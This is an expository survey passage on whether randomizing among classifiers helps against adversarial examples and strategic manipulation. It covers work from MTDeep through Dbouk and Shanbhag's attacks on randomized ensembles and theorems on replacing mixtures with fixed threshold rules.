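The first game for neural networks resembled the one with filters A and B. In *MTDeep*, Sengupta, Chakraborti and Kambhampati (2017) gave the operator a few trained networks and the attacker a list of attacks, each tailored to one network. An image comes from an attacker with probability α and from an honest user otherwise, and the operator tries to maximize average accuracy over both. They modelled this as a Stackelberg game in which the operator draws a network for each image.

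One test used handwritten digits and three networks of different designs. The table gives the share of digits that each network misclassified.

| Network | Unaltered digits | Attack on the convolutional network | Attack on the perceptron | Attack on the recurrent network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional | 0.9% | 88.4% | 52.5% | 25.4% |
| Multilayer perceptron | 1.7% | 63.6% | 98.0% | 61.9% |
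| Recurrent | 1.3% | 64.3% | 75.9% | 90.4% |

If every image is an attack, the best single network is the convolutional one, which misclassifies 88.4% of them. In equilibrium, the operator uses it 27.4% of the time, the perceptron 6.1% and the recurrent network 66.5%. Every attack in the table then succeeds about 71% of the time. Choosing the three networks with equal probability does worse, at about 76%, because it uses the fragile perceptron too often.

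In the same table, the equilibrium mixture has a clean error of 1.2%, compared with 0.9% for the convolutional network alone. The mixture is the better choice once attacks make up about 2% of the images.

The loss of accuracy on unaltered images was larger on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. The operator had six well-known networks, and each attack added one fixed pattern to every image. The equilibrium mixture labelled 42% of attacked images correctly, against 22% for the best single network. But it used CaffeNet, the least accurate of the six on unaltered images, 17% of the time. From the payoffs that Sengupta and colleagues list, the mixture labels about 91.7% of unaltered images correctly, against about 95.5% for ResNet-152, the most accurate network. The mixture therefore beats ResNet-152 alone only if more than about one image in eight is attacked. When no images are attacked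 (α = 0), MTDeep always uses the most accurate network.

Sengupta and colleagues also tried digit classifiers trained to resist attacks, and reported that the mixture misclassified 24%, compared with 20% for the convolutional network alone. The mixture can't be an equilibrium strategy, because the operator could have kept the error to 20% by using only the convolutional network. Their payoff table gives 16% for a mixture of about 60% convolutional network and 40% perceptron. They measured the strongest attack on only 20 digits, so none of these three error rates is reliable.

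The more serious weakness is that the attacker's list contains no attack designed to fool several networks at once. *Moving Target Defense for Deep Visual Sensing against Adversarial Examples* (2019) raises this objection to defenses that draw from three to six models known to the attacker.

### An attacker who randomizes

Perdomo and Singer, whose attacker randomizes against a known set of classifiers, studied the mirror image of this problem. The attacker looks for a probability distribution q over changes v within the limit that achieves

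max over q of [min over classifiers c of P(c mislabels x + v)].

The best q minimizes the highest accuracy that any of the classifiers achieves against it, as the spammer's 40/60 split did in the two-filter game. Attacking the average of the classifiers instead can fail badly, because the resulting change may leave one of them with perfect accuracy.

The algorithm must repeatedly find the most harmful change against a given mixture of classifiers. With n classifiers and k possible labels, the space of images divides into at most kⁿ regions, and each classifier assigns a single label throughout a region. The attacker therefore only has to look for one reachable point in each region and pick the most harmful of these points. For linear classifiers the regions are convex, which makes each search a standard optimization problem.

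With ten labels, the number of regions grows from 1,000 for three classifiers to ten billion for ten. Perdomo and Singer proved that the problem is NP-hard in general when the number of classifiers grows with the number of features, so nobody knows a fast exact method and most researchers doubt that one exists.

The attacker can skip the search if some reachable image fools all the classifiers, because that image defeats any random draw, like a message that passes both filters. Perdomo and Singer reported that such an image often exists in their experiments, and they gave a faster method for finding it under natural conditions. The difficulty of the search is therefore a weaker argument for drawing from many classifiers than it might seem.

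### Why fixed strategies never settle

The operator in these games chooses from a short list of classifiers. Pinot and colleagues instead allowed any classifier that separates two classes by the sign of a continuous score, and asked whether a single one could be the best against every attack.

They first had to weaken the attacker. If alterations are free, the attacker has no reason to leave any image alone, even one that the classifier already gets wrong. With two bell-shaped classes, for example, the attacker can push both towards the boundary while the operator's best boundary stays where it was, which is a trivial equilibrium. Pinot and colleagues therefore charged the attacker for altering images:

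attacker's payoff = error rate under attack − λ × share of images altered,

where λ is between 0 and 1. The operator's loss is the same quantity, so the game stays zero-sum. In a second version, the charge depends on how far the attacker moves the images.

With either penalty, the game has no equilibrium in pure strategies. To illustrate the proof, suppose a spam filter flags scores of 5 or more and the attacker can change any score by up to 1. The attacker lowers all the spam that scores between 5 and 6 until it passes. The attacker leaves legitimate mail in that range unchanged, because the filter already flags it by mistake and altering it would add a penalty of λ with no benefit. All the mail left between 5 and 6 is now legitimate, so the operator should accept it, and the filter is no longer a best response to the attack.

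The same argument applies to every fixed classifier, provided that both classes occur throughout the space of inputs. This includes networks produced by adversarial training, the standard defence, which trains a network on images altered to fool it. Pinot and colleagues concluded that there is always a new best attack against a network trained this way. This result alone doesn't show that a random classifier would do better.

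### How a mixture beats a given classifier

Pinot and colleagues took any fixed classifier h₁ and the attacker's best response to it. They built a second classifier, h₂, which gives the opposite label to h₁ in the strip that the attack has emptied next to the boundary, and the same label everywhere else. The operator uses h₁ with probability α and h₂ with probability 1 − α. If α is greater than both λ and 1 − λ but less than 1, the mixture does strictly better than h₁ when each faces its own worst attack.

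Suppose the two classes are cats and dogs, and the strip contains images that h₁ labels as cats but that an attacker could push across the boundary. Let λ = 0.4 and α = 0.7. The table gives the operator's loss per image, minus the attacker's charge.

| Images | h₁ alone | Mixture |
|---|---|---|
| Cats in the strip | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Dogs in the strip | 1 | 0.7 |
| Cats just beyond the strip | 0 | 0 |
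| Dogs that the attacker can push into the strip | 0.6 | 0.3 |

1. The attacker pushes the cats in the strip across the boundary, where both classifiers call them dogs. This earns 1 − 0.4 = 0.6 in either case.
2. The dogs in the strip fool h₁ without any alteration. They fool the mixture only when the operator draws h₁, which happens 70% of the time. Pushing them deeper into cat territory would fool both classifiers but earn only 0.6.
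3. The cats beyond the strip face a new threat, since the attacker can push them into the strip, where h₂ calls them dogs. That works 30% of the time and costs 0.4, so the attacker leaves them alone.
4. The remaining dogs are on the correct side of the boundary. Pushing them into the strip always fools h₁ but fools the mixture only 70% of the time, so it earns 0.3 instead of 0.6.

Nothing gets worse for the operator, and both groups of dogs improve by 1 − α. The total gain is therefore

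(1 − α) × (share of all images that are dogs in the strip or dogs that the attacker can push into it).

Since α must exceed 1 − λ, the factor 1 − α is smaller than λ. If λ is 0.01, the operator must use h₂ less than 1% of the time, and the gain is less than 1% of those dogs. As λ goes to zero, so does the gain that the proof guarantees. The theorem shows that a mixture can beat any given fixed classifier when the attacker is penalized for each altered image, but not for adversarial risk as usually defined, which has no such penalty.

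The proof also leaves out the error without an attack. In that case, 30% of the time, the mixture mislabels the cats in the strip and correctly labels the dogs there. If h₁ is sensible, the strip contains more cats than dogs, so mixing raises the clean error.

### The CIFAR-10 results

The algorithm, which Pinot and colleagues called Boosted Adversarial Training, follows the proof.

1. Train a first network by adversarial training. The attack is projected gradient descent (PGD), which changes an image in small steps that raise the network's error and pulls back any change that exceeds the limit.
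2. Use PGD to alter the training images so that they fool the first network.
3. Train a second network in the ordinary way on the altered images, with their correct labels.
4. For each new image, use the first network with probability 0.8 and the second with probability 0.2.

Trial and error gave the 80/20 split. The table shows the accuracy on CIFAR-10.

| Classifier | Unaltered images | PGD attack | Carlini and Wagner's attack |
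|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 88% | 0% | 0% |
| Adversarially trained network | 83% | 42% | 35% |
| Mixture | 80% | 55% | 53% |

The last column covers the largest changes allowed in that attack. Compared with the adversarially trained network, the mixture loses 3 points of accuracy on unaltered images and gains 13 under PGD. If these figures are right, the mixture is the better choice when attacks make up more than about a fifth of the input. On CIFAR-100, a similar image collection with 100 classes, it loses 2 points and gains 14.

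Some of the gain came from the choice of first network rather than from mixing. Pinot and colleagues started the mixture with a version that had higher accuracy under attack than the one in the table. It got 77% of unaltered images right and 46% under PGD. Compared with that network, the mixture gains 9 points under attack and 3 points on unaltered images.

Even the 9 points may be too many. The second network had only ordinary training, and the ordinary network in the table got nothing right under attack. Suppose the attacker can always fool the second network too. PGD fools the first network on 54% of images, and the mixture gets those right at most 20% of the time. On the other 46%, the attacker can go after the second network, which leaves the mixture right at most 80% of the time. Its robust accuracy is then at most

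0.54 × 0.2 + 0.46 × 0.8 = 47.6%,

which is 7 points below the reported figure. Either the second network was much harder to fool than an ordinary one, or the attack missed alterations that would have worked.

Pinot and colleagues tested their mixture with an attack that used the exact probabilities of the two networks, and doubling the number of steps didn't make it stronger. But they warned that their method came with no guarantee and that better attacks always turn up. Later attacks did lower some of the scores from this period.

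### An equilibrium when both sides randomize

Pinot and colleagues left open whether the game has an equilibrium when both players may randomize. Meunier and colleagues answered this in 2021 for the standard game, which does not penalize alterations within the limit.

The operator chooses a probability distribution over classifiers, for example over all possible weights of a network. For each image, the attacker chooses a probability distribution over the altered images within the limit. An attacker who already knows the operator's mixture gains nothing by randomizing, because for each image some single alteration is at least as harmful as any random choice.

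Randomizing helps an attacker who has to commit first. In the three-point example, if the attacker always moved the inputs at 0 to the right, the defender could choose the rule that answers −1 there, and the risk would fall to 1/2. If the attacker instead moves each of these inputs left or right with equal probability, the risk is at least 3/4 under either rule.

The main theorem extends von Neumann's minimax theorem to this game. The lowest adversarial risk the operator can reach by mixing equals the highest risk the attacker can guarantee without knowing the mixture. The expected loss is linear in each player's probabilities, and the attacker's set of strategies is convex and compact (roughly, closed and bounded), so a more general minimax theorem applies. The loss has to be bounded, and an image exactly on the decision boundary has to count as an error.

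The attacker always has a best strategy, but the operator may not, because the best mixture can be a limit that no mixture of allowed classifiers reaches. The theorem therefore guarantees an approximate equilibrium, to any desired precision. An exact equilibrium exists if the operator's set of classifiers is compact and the loss varies suitably with the weights, and it always exists when the operator has a finite number of models.

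These results imply that the best mixture can't be worse than the best fixed classifier, but not that it is better. Meunier and colleagues noted cases where the two perform equally well, including when two classes lie far enough apart and when both the loss and the set of weights are convex, so that the operator can average the weights, as in the 2012 spam game. They left open exactly when randomizing is necessary, which researchers later studied by proving theorems on replacing a mixture with one fixed classifier.

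### Computing the best mixture

With a finite set of trained models, the operator only has to choose the probability of using each one. The adversarial risk is a convex function of these probabilities, so a descent algorithm can't get stuck at a poor local minimum. Meunier and colleagues started with equal probabilities and repeated a three-step procedure.

1. For each training image, find the alteration that the current mixture is most likely to mislabel.
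2. Measure each model's error on the altered images.
3. Lower the probabilities of the models with the most errors and raise the others, keeping the total at 1.

The distance from the best mixture shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the number of rounds. With ten models, it takes about 16,000 rounds to guarantee a mixture within 5 percentage points of the best one, even if the first step is always exact.

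The first step is the hard one, for the same reason as in Perdomo and Singer's attack, so Meunier and colleagues also gave a version that samples alterations at random and replaces the maximum with a smooth average weighted toward the most harmful samples. *Game Theoretic Mixed Experts for Combinational Adversarial Machine Learning* (2022) avoids the problem by returning to a finite game, a table of known attacks and defences, which linear programming can solve.

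In a test with ten linear classifiers on artificial data, the best mixture beat the best single classifier only when the attacker could move points by more than 2. The centres of the two classes were 3 apart, so such an attacker was very strong.

On CIFAR-10, Meunier and colleagues trained the networks together with the probabilities of choosing each one, using PGD against the whole mixture. Mixtures of two to four networks were a little over 1 percentage point more accurate under attack than a single adversarially trained network, with no loss of accuracy on unaltered images. Training took about four times as long for two networks and twelve times as long for four. They kept the better of two runs for each set-up, and said the experiments required too much computation to support precise conclusions.

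## 2022 to 2026: when one fixed classifier does as well as a mixture

By 2021 the best experimental argument for mixing neural networks was a CIFAR-10 result by Pinot and colleagues, whose mixture seemed to gain 13 points of accuracy under attack. That gain disappeared in 2022. Researchers then worked out when a mixture can beat a fixed classifier, and found that the conditions are narrow for filters that only separate spam from legitimate mail.

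### The 2020 mixture, measured again

*Adversarial Vulnerability of Randomized Ensembles* (Dbouk and Shanbhag, 2022) rebuilt the mixture with five network architectures and four image datasets. As in 2020, the first network was trained adversarially and the second on images altered to fool the first. Dbouk and Shanbhag chose the probabilities that did best under the standard attack, about 90% for the first network and 10% for the second. They then tested the same mixtures with an attack designed for classifiers that pick a network at random.

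The table gives the share of attacked images that each classifier labelled correctly. The attacker could change each colour value by up to the usual limit of 8, or 4 for ImageNet.

| Image collection | First network alone | Mixture, standard attack | Mixture, new attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN (house numbers) | 53.6% | 66.0% | 52.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | 45.7% | 61.1% | 40.7% |
| CIFAR-100 | 22.3% | 33.4% | 17.5% |
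| ImageNet | 24.3% | 35.9% | 19.5% |

The mixture went from well ahead of the single network to behind it on all four datasets. On CIFAR-10, the mixture's measured accuracy fell by 14 to 20 points for all five designs and ended 3 to 6 points below the single network's.

The single network had an easier test in this comparison because its figures come from the standard attack. But when Dbouk and Shanbhag varied the split and used the new attack throughout, the best choice in every case was to use only the first network.

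The 40.7% is about what the mixture would score if the second network were useless. If every attack that fools the first network also fools the second, and the attacker can fool the second on all the other images too, the mixture is right only when the operator draws the first network on an image where it withstands attack. This happens 0.9 × 45.7% = 41.1% of the time.

The standard attack had looked stronger than it was because it raises the average loss of the two networks. The altered image with the highest average loss may fool neither network, even when another permitted alteration would fool one of them. Giving the attack ten random restarts didn't fix this, and the mixture's apparent accuracy on CIFAR-10 rose slightly, to 63.0%.

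Dbouk and Shanbhag also tested three networks that other researchers had trained to have different weaknesses. Each network correctly labelled about 87% of the images made to fool another one and none of those made to fool itself. A payoff table like the one in MTDeep would list one attack per network. By that table, choosing a network at random with equal probability would give an accuracy of (0 + 87 + 87)/3 = 58%. Under the new attack, the accuracy was 14.9%. Most of the difference arises because the table has no column for alterations that fool several networks at once.

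### When mixing two classifiers helps

A year later, the same two researchers asked when choosing a classifier at random can help against an attacker who plays perfectly (*On the Robustness of Randomized Ensembles to Adversarial Perturbations*, 2023). The operator uses the first classifier with probability α and the second with probability 1 − α. Dbouk and Shanbhag sorted inputs by what the attacker can do to each one within the permitted range.

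- If some alteration fools both classifiers, the attack always works. Call the share of such inputs b.
- If the attacker can fool either classifier, but never both with the same alteration, the attacker goes for the one in heavier use and succeeds with probability max(α, 1 − α). Call this share e.
- If only the first classifier can be fooled, the attack works with probability α, and if only the second can, with probability 1 − α. Call these shares f₁ and f₂.
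- On the remaining inputs, the attack fails.

The mixture's adversarial risk is therefore

b + e × max(α, 1 − α) + f₁α + f₂(1 − α).

Used alone, the first classifier has adversarial risk η₁ = b + e + f₁ and the second has η₂ = b + e + f₂, so f₁ − f₂ = η₁ − η₂. Moving α away from ½ towards the better classifier changes the risk by two amounts. The e term rises at rate e, and the other terms fall at rate |η₁ − η₂|. If

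e > |η₁ − η₂|,

the even split is the unique best choice, with risk (η₁ + η₂ − e)/2. Otherwise the operator does best with the better classifier alone. For example, if the two classifiers have risks of 54% and 58% and e is 10%, the even split has a risk of 51%, three points below the better one.

Dbouk and Shanbhag noticed that Vorobeychik and Li had found a similar all-or-half rule in 2014, for an attacker trying to copy a filter. The 60/40 split in the two-filter game doesn't contradict the rule, because the spammer there had to pick one rewriting for the whole campaign, while under adversarial risk the attacker chooses the best alteration for each message.

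The condition also explains the collapse of the 2020 mixture. The attacker could always fool the second network, so η₂ was 1. A mixture of two classifiers can have an adversarial risk below half the larger of their two risks only if the better classifier does too, so this mixture could not classify more than 50% of attacked images correctly. The 61.1% reported for CIFAR-10 was therefore impossible. For network designs whose first member had more than 50% accuracy under attack, no choice of mixing probabilities could have helped.

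With three classifiers, the best set of probabilities is always one of ten candidates: one classifier alone, an even split between two, an even split among all three, or ½ for one and ¼ for each of the other two. With more than three, Dbouk and Shanbhag find the best probabilities step by step, much as Meunier and colleagues did.

### How much a mixture can gain

If the classifiers are numbered from the most robust to the least, a mixture of them can't have an adversarial risk below the smallest of

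η₁, η₂/2, η₃/3, …

Mixing four networks that each have a risk of 50% could in principle reduce the risk to 12.5%. That would require that no single alteration fool two of them, but in practice alterations that fool one network often fool another.

Drawing a network at random is also never worse under attack than using the weakest member alone, because the attacker's chance of success is an average over the members, and that average can't exceed the chance of success against the weakest. A voting ensemble, which averages the networks' outputs, has no such guarantee and in some constructed cases does worse than every member.

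Dbouk and Shanbhag used these results to design a training method, BARRE. It trains the first network adversarially. Each later network starts as a copy of the previous one and trains on images altered to fool the whole current mixture, itself included, so that every member has some robustness. BARRE also updates the probabilities of using each network during training.

The table compares a single network, a BARRE mixture of four and a fixed voting ensemble of four on CIFAR-10. Each cell gives the accuracy on unaltered images, then the accuracy under the new attack.

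| Network design | Single network | Random draw from four | Vote among four |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-20 | 73.2% / 42.0% | 76.0% / 46.4% | 77.0% / 46.3% |
| MobileNetV1 | 79.0% / 46.2% | 79.5% / 49.4% | 80.1% / 49.4% |
| ResNet-18 | 81.0% / 48.7% | 83.5% / 52.1% | 85.1% / 52.2% |

The mixture is 3 to 4 points more accurate under attack and is also more accurate on unaltered images. Drawing a network at random only averages the networks' accuracy on unaltered images, so the later networks must have been better than the first. Training four ResNet-18 networks separately and drawing among them already gives 51.4% accuracy under attack, which is most of the improvement.

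The vote does as well as the random draw under attack and slightly better on unaltered images. The random draw saves computing, because the operator runs one network per image instead of all four. This is a good reason to randomize on a small device, but the benefit doesn't depend on the attacker's uncertainty. Dbouk and Shanbhag also note that one larger network, trained adversarially, can match the vote with the same amount of computing.

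### The matching-pennies gap

The condition for two classifiers has a general form. Gnecco Heredia, Pydi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Role of Randomization in Adversarially Robust Classification*, showed that for any mixture

adversarial risk of the mixture = average adversarial risk of its members − average gap,

where the gap for an input is the probability of drawing a classifier that the attacker could fool on its own, minus the highest probability of error that a single alteration can achieve. They named it after matching pennies, a game in which one player wins if two coins match and the other wins if they don't. If the attacker can rewrite a message to evade filter A or filter B but not both, and the operator uses A 60% of the time, the gap is 1 − 0.6 = 0.4.

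The mixture beats the best single member only if the average gap is larger than what the operator loses by sometimes using worse members. Some families of classifiers have no gap. When the boundaries are parallel, for example, an alteration that gets past the strictest boundary also gets past the others, so drawing the threshold of a linear spam score at random doesn't reduce adversarial risk. The savings from random thresholds in the password and card-payment games came from attackers settling for weaker attacks, which adversarial risk doesn't measure.

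At the other extreme, Gnecco Heredia and colleagues describe one input surrounded by infinitely many linear classifiers, each fooled by exactly one alteration that fools none of the others. Each classifier used alone has an adversarial risk of 1, while choosing one uniformly at random gives a risk of 0. The comparison is a little unfair because only one class ever occurs. A fixed classifier that always gave that label would be perfect, but it isn't in the family the operator is allowed to use.

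### Turning a mixture into a fixed rule

The same paper proves that, with two classes, an operator can always turn a mixture into a fixed rule that is at least as robust.

Let h(x) be the probability that the mixture flags message x. For each level t between 0 and 1, there is a fixed rule that flags x whenever h(x) is greater than t. If the operator draws t uniformly at random, the resulting rule flags x with probability h(x), so the mixture is equivalent to a random choice among these threshold rules.

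Now let the spammer respond. Against the mixture, the spammer sends the permitted version of the message with the lowest h. The same version is also the best one against every threshold rule, because if it scores above t, so do all the others. Learning t in advance wouldn't help the spammer. If the attacker can also alter legitimate mail to get it flagged, the version with the highest h is the worst one for every rule in the same way. So

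adversarial risk of the mixture = average, over t, of the adversarial risk of the rule with level t.

An average can't be smaller than its smallest term, so at least one of the fixed rules does as well as the mixture. (The equation holds when h takes finitely many values or is continuous. Otherwise the average can be smaller than the mixture's risk, which favours the fixed rules even more.)

The 2008 inequality for hidden draws is an equality only if one version of the message is a best response to every filter the operator might draw. Threshold rules meet that condition, so the operator gains nothing by hiding t.

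### The two filters again

When filter A is used 60% of the time and B 40%, a message's flagging probability can only be 0, 0.4, 0.6 or 1. At levels below 0.4, a flag from either filter is enough. At levels from 0.4 up to 0.6, A must flag the message, and at higher levels both filters must. The table uses the earlier false positive rates of 0.2% for A and 0.6% for B, and assumes that the two filters never wrongly flag the same message. It also assumes that the spammer can rewrite a spam message to evade either filter, but not both at once.

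| Fixed rule | Weight | Legitimate mail flagged | Spam that passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flag if either filter does | 0.4 | 0.8% | 0% |
| Flag if A does | 0.2 | 0.2% | 100% |
| Flag if both filters do | 0.4 | 0% | 100% |
| Weighted average | | 0.36% | 60% |

The averages are the mixture's error rates. Against the mixture, the spammer evades A, the filter used more often, and gets through 60% of the time.

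The best fixed rule depends on how bad a false positive is. Suppose there is as much of this spam as legitimate mail, and the operator considers one false positive as bad as k missed spam messages. For each pair of one spam and one legitimate message, the average loss is 0.008k for flagging a message when either filter does, 1 for flagging it only when both do, and 0.6 + 0.0036k for the mixture. The first rule is best when k is below 125 and the second when k is above 125. The mixture is never best, and at k = 125, where the two fixed rules tie with a loss of 1, its loss is 1.05.

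The second rule stops none of this spam, so an operator with a high k does best to give up on stopping it. Randomizing doesn't change that; it only spreads the operator's errors between the two options.

The three-point example from Meunier and colleagues works out the same way. Its fair coin toss between two rules had an adversarial risk of 3/4. Thresholding gives two fixed rules. The first answers +1 if either original rule does, and its risk is 1. The second answers +1 only if both do, which never happens, so it always answers −1 and its risk is 1/2. The two risks average 3/4, the same as the risk of the coin toss.

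The theorem also covers other random classifiers, such as defences that add random noise to the input before classifying it. Thresholding one of these gives a version of randomized smoothing, which labels an input by the classifier's votes on many noisy copies. *Distributional Adversarial Loss* (2024) gives a general way to turn a classifier that adds noise into a fixed one that keeps its performance, and does the same for procedures that certify a distance within which the label can't change.

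### Limits of the theorem

The operator must be free to use the threshold rule. "Flag if either filter does" requires running both filters on every message, which takes more computation than running one drawn at random. M classifiers with equal probabilities give only M threshold rules, but unequal probabilities can give up to 2^M. The theorem doesn't identify the best rule, so the operator has to estimate the risk of each.

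A mixture can also do better than any fixed rule the operator can use when the form of the rule is restricted. In one of Gnecco Heredia and colleagues' examples, the best linear classifier has an adversarial risk of 1/3, and an even mixture of two linear classifiers has a risk of 1/4. Thresholding the mixture gives a fixed rule that is at least as good, but its boundary has a corner, so an operator limited to linear classifiers can't use it. Gnecco Heredia and colleagues also proved that randomizing never lowers adversarial risk if, for any two rules the operator can use, the operator can also use the rule that flags an input when either does and the rule that flags it only when both do.

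This partly explains why the theory before 2023 seemed to contradict itself. Several researchers had proved that, for two classes, a fixed classifier is optimal among all possible classifiers. Others had shown mixtures beating every classifier in a limited family, which is compatible with the first result. In the third result in the dispute, Pinot and colleagues proved that a mixture beats any given fixed classifier when the attacker is penalized for altering an image.

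The theorem doesn't cover a spammer who pays for each change. Its proof assumes that, whatever the filter, the spammer prefers the version of a message least likely to be flagged, and a spammer who pays for changes doesn't always send that version. With the two boundaries from 2008, using the strict one a little over 40% of the time made the spammer give up, although the same spammer would have changed the message to get past the lenient boundary if it had been the only one. In such cases the mixture does better than the average of its threshold rules, and possibly better than all of them.

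The theorem also concerns average error, where each message gets one attempt. Gnecco Heredia and colleagues note that other researchers have studied attackers who need only one success in N independent tries. Repeated tries help these attackers when the classifier is drawn at random each time, as in the two-filter game, but not when it is fixed. This strengthens the case for a fixed classifier.

### More than two classes

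With three or more classes, a fixed classifier can do worse than a mixture. In *Unveiling the Role of Randomization in Multiclass Adversarial Classification*, Gnecco Heredia, Sammut and colleagues (2025) explain why by representing the data as a graph.

Suppose there are finitely many possible inputs, each with a class. Two inputs of different classes are in conflict if the attacker can alter both into the same input. A fixed classifier gives that altered input only one label, so it misclassifies at least one of the two. It can therefore protect a set of inputs only if no two of them are in conflict, and its lowest possible adversarial risk is the smallest total probability of inputs that must be left out to remove every conflict.

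Their first example has five equally likely inputs, all of different classes, arranged in a ring so that each conflicts only with its two neighbours. A fixed classifier can protect at most two of the five, since any third would be next to one of them, so its adversarial risk is at least 3/5. A random classifier can toss a fair coin between the two possible labels when an altered input could have come from either of two neighbours. The attacker can then make it wrong on any input half the time but no more, so its risk is 1/2.

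The difference of 1/10 is the randomization gap. A ring of five can't occur with two classes, because every conflict is then between a spam message and a legitimate one. The two must alternate around the ring, so it has an even number of inputs. The fixed classifier can protect every other input, say all the legitimate mail, and get half of them right, as the mixture does.

In general, finding the best fixed classifier is a set packing problem. The operator chooses which inputs to protect so that their total probability is as large as possible, with at most one from any group that the attacker can make identical. The best random classifier solves the same problem with fractions allowed, so it can protect an input with probability ½. This fractional version is a linear program, which computers solve efficiently, while the fixed version is an integer program, which can be very hard to solve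 when large.

A gap can appear only if the conflicts contain at least one of three structures.

- The first is a hole, a ring of more than three inputs with no conflicts across it, such as the ring of five.
- An anti-hole is the reverse, a set of inputs whose missing conflicts form a hole.
- The third is a group of inputs that are all in conflict pairwise but that the attacker can't turn into one common input.

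Three inputs of different classes are enough for the third structure. If the perturbation regions of each pair overlap but no point lies in all three, a fixed classifier can be robust on only one input, so its risk is 2/3. Choosing between the two classes with a fair coin in each overlap lowers the risk to 1/2, a gap of 1/6.

If the three do meet at one point, the gap disappears. *Statistical Inference for Adversarial Training* (2026) gives an example in which the optimal classifier chooses each label with probability 1/3 at the meeting point and has an adversarial risk of 2/3. A classifier that always gave the first label would also be wrong on two thirds of the data, so choosing at random doesn't lower the risk. The paper nevertheless argues that a robust classifier has to choose at random there, because an attacker could exploit any other split.

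The example is more useful as a warning about estimation errors. If one class moves even slightly, so that it no longer meets the others, the optimal risk drops from 2/3 to 1/3, and the best classifier stops giving that label at the old meeting point. An operator who estimates the data slightly wrong can therefore end up with a random rule quite different from the best one.

None of the three structures guarantees a gap, and Gnecco Heredia and colleagues expect that no quick test can tell exactly which data have one. They constructed data for which the gap approaches 1/2, so that under attack a randomized classifier can be right about half the time while every fixed one is almost always wrong. These examples have finitely many inputs. They show how much randomizing can help when there are many classes, but not how often real photographs conflict in this way.

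### Applicants who respond to the rule

A separate literature, called strategic classification, covers the other exception, attackers who must spend money or effort to make their changes. The people being classified are applicants for a loan or a university place. They know the rule and will work to look better qualified, without becoming so, if the gain is worth the effort.

Braverman and Garg (2020), in *The Role of Randomness and Noise in Strategic Classification*, studied random rules for applicants described by one number, such as a test score. In their example, scores run from 1 to 100, applicants with 50 or more are qualified, and raising a score by one point costs a third of what admission is worth. If the university admits everyone with at least 52, it makes no mistakes, because applicants with 50 or 51 raise their scores to 52, while an applicant with 49 does not, since the cost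 would equal the value of admission.

Those two qualified applicants have wasted effort worth 2/3 and 1/3 of a place. Braverman and Garg subtract this waste from accuracy and call the result efficiency. Suppose there is one applicant at each score, and the university instead accepts a score of 49 with probability 1/3, a score of 50 with probability 2/3, and everyone from 51 up. Each extra point then raises the chance of acceptance by at most 1/3, which is not enough to justify the effort, so nobody tries to raise their score. The university makes 2/3 of a mistake on average and no effort is wasted, so the total loss falls from 1 to 2/3. No fixed cutoff has a loss below 1.

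They proved that this holds widely. If lowering a score is free and one big change never costs more than several small ones, the most efficient random rule gives no one a reason to change anything. They also found cases where a random rule is more accurate than any fixed one.

But the university then has a reason to break its promise, because once nobody is altering their score, a plain cutoff at 50 would be perfectly accurate. Braverman and Garg proved that whenever a published random rule is more accurate than every fixed rule, its owner could do even better by secretly using a different rule. Applicants who expect this will start altering their scores again. A spam filter's operator faces the same temptation if a random rule deters spammers, since the extra false positives look pointless once the attacks stop.

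Geary and Gouk (2025), in *Strategic Classification with Randomised Classifiers*, tried to remove the restriction to one number. Their learner draws a new classifier for every applicant. They claim that the best mixture is strictly better than any fixed classifier if the best fixed classifier still makes mistakes and there are two equally good fixed classifiers that applicants would respond to in entirely different ways. They also proved that learning a mixture from data takes no more examples, in order of magnitude, than learning a fixed classifier.

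Their proof of strict improvement assumes that the best response for the person being classified is also the worst one for the learner. That is true of spammers but not always of applicants. Suppose a qualified applicant needs one change to pass the first classifier and another to pass the second, and each change takes effort worth three quarters of the value of acceptance. Against either classifier alone, the applicant makes the change and is correctly accepted. If the learner picks between the classifiers with equal probability, one change gives only a half chance of acceptance and two take more effort than acceptance is worth, so the applicant does nothing and both classifiers wrongly reject them. If there is also an unqualified applicant whom both classifiers always accept, the two conditions hold, yet every mixture of the classifiers is worse than either alone. The result seems to also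 require that altering features always makes decisions less accurate.

### Obstacles in practice

Some institutions may not be allowed to randomize. Braverman and Garg give the example of a law requiring identical outcomes for applicants with identical features. They also note that when many universities choose from the same applicants, each has little reason to accept the drawbacks of a random rule whose benefits they all share. They suggest making the information noisier instead, for instance by restricting what the university may see, since an institution can commit to that more easily than to ignoring something it knows. In some of their examples, this also improves accuracy and is fairer to a minority group whose members face different costs of changing their features.

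Because of the threshold theorem, a mail operator that can run all its filters on every message has much less reason to accept such difficulties. Dbouk and Shanbhag experimented only on images, so the direct evidence on spam is still the small set of simulated attacks from 2008 to 2016. SpamAssassin, the filter in the first of those simulations, still uses fixed points for each test and a fixed threshold by default.
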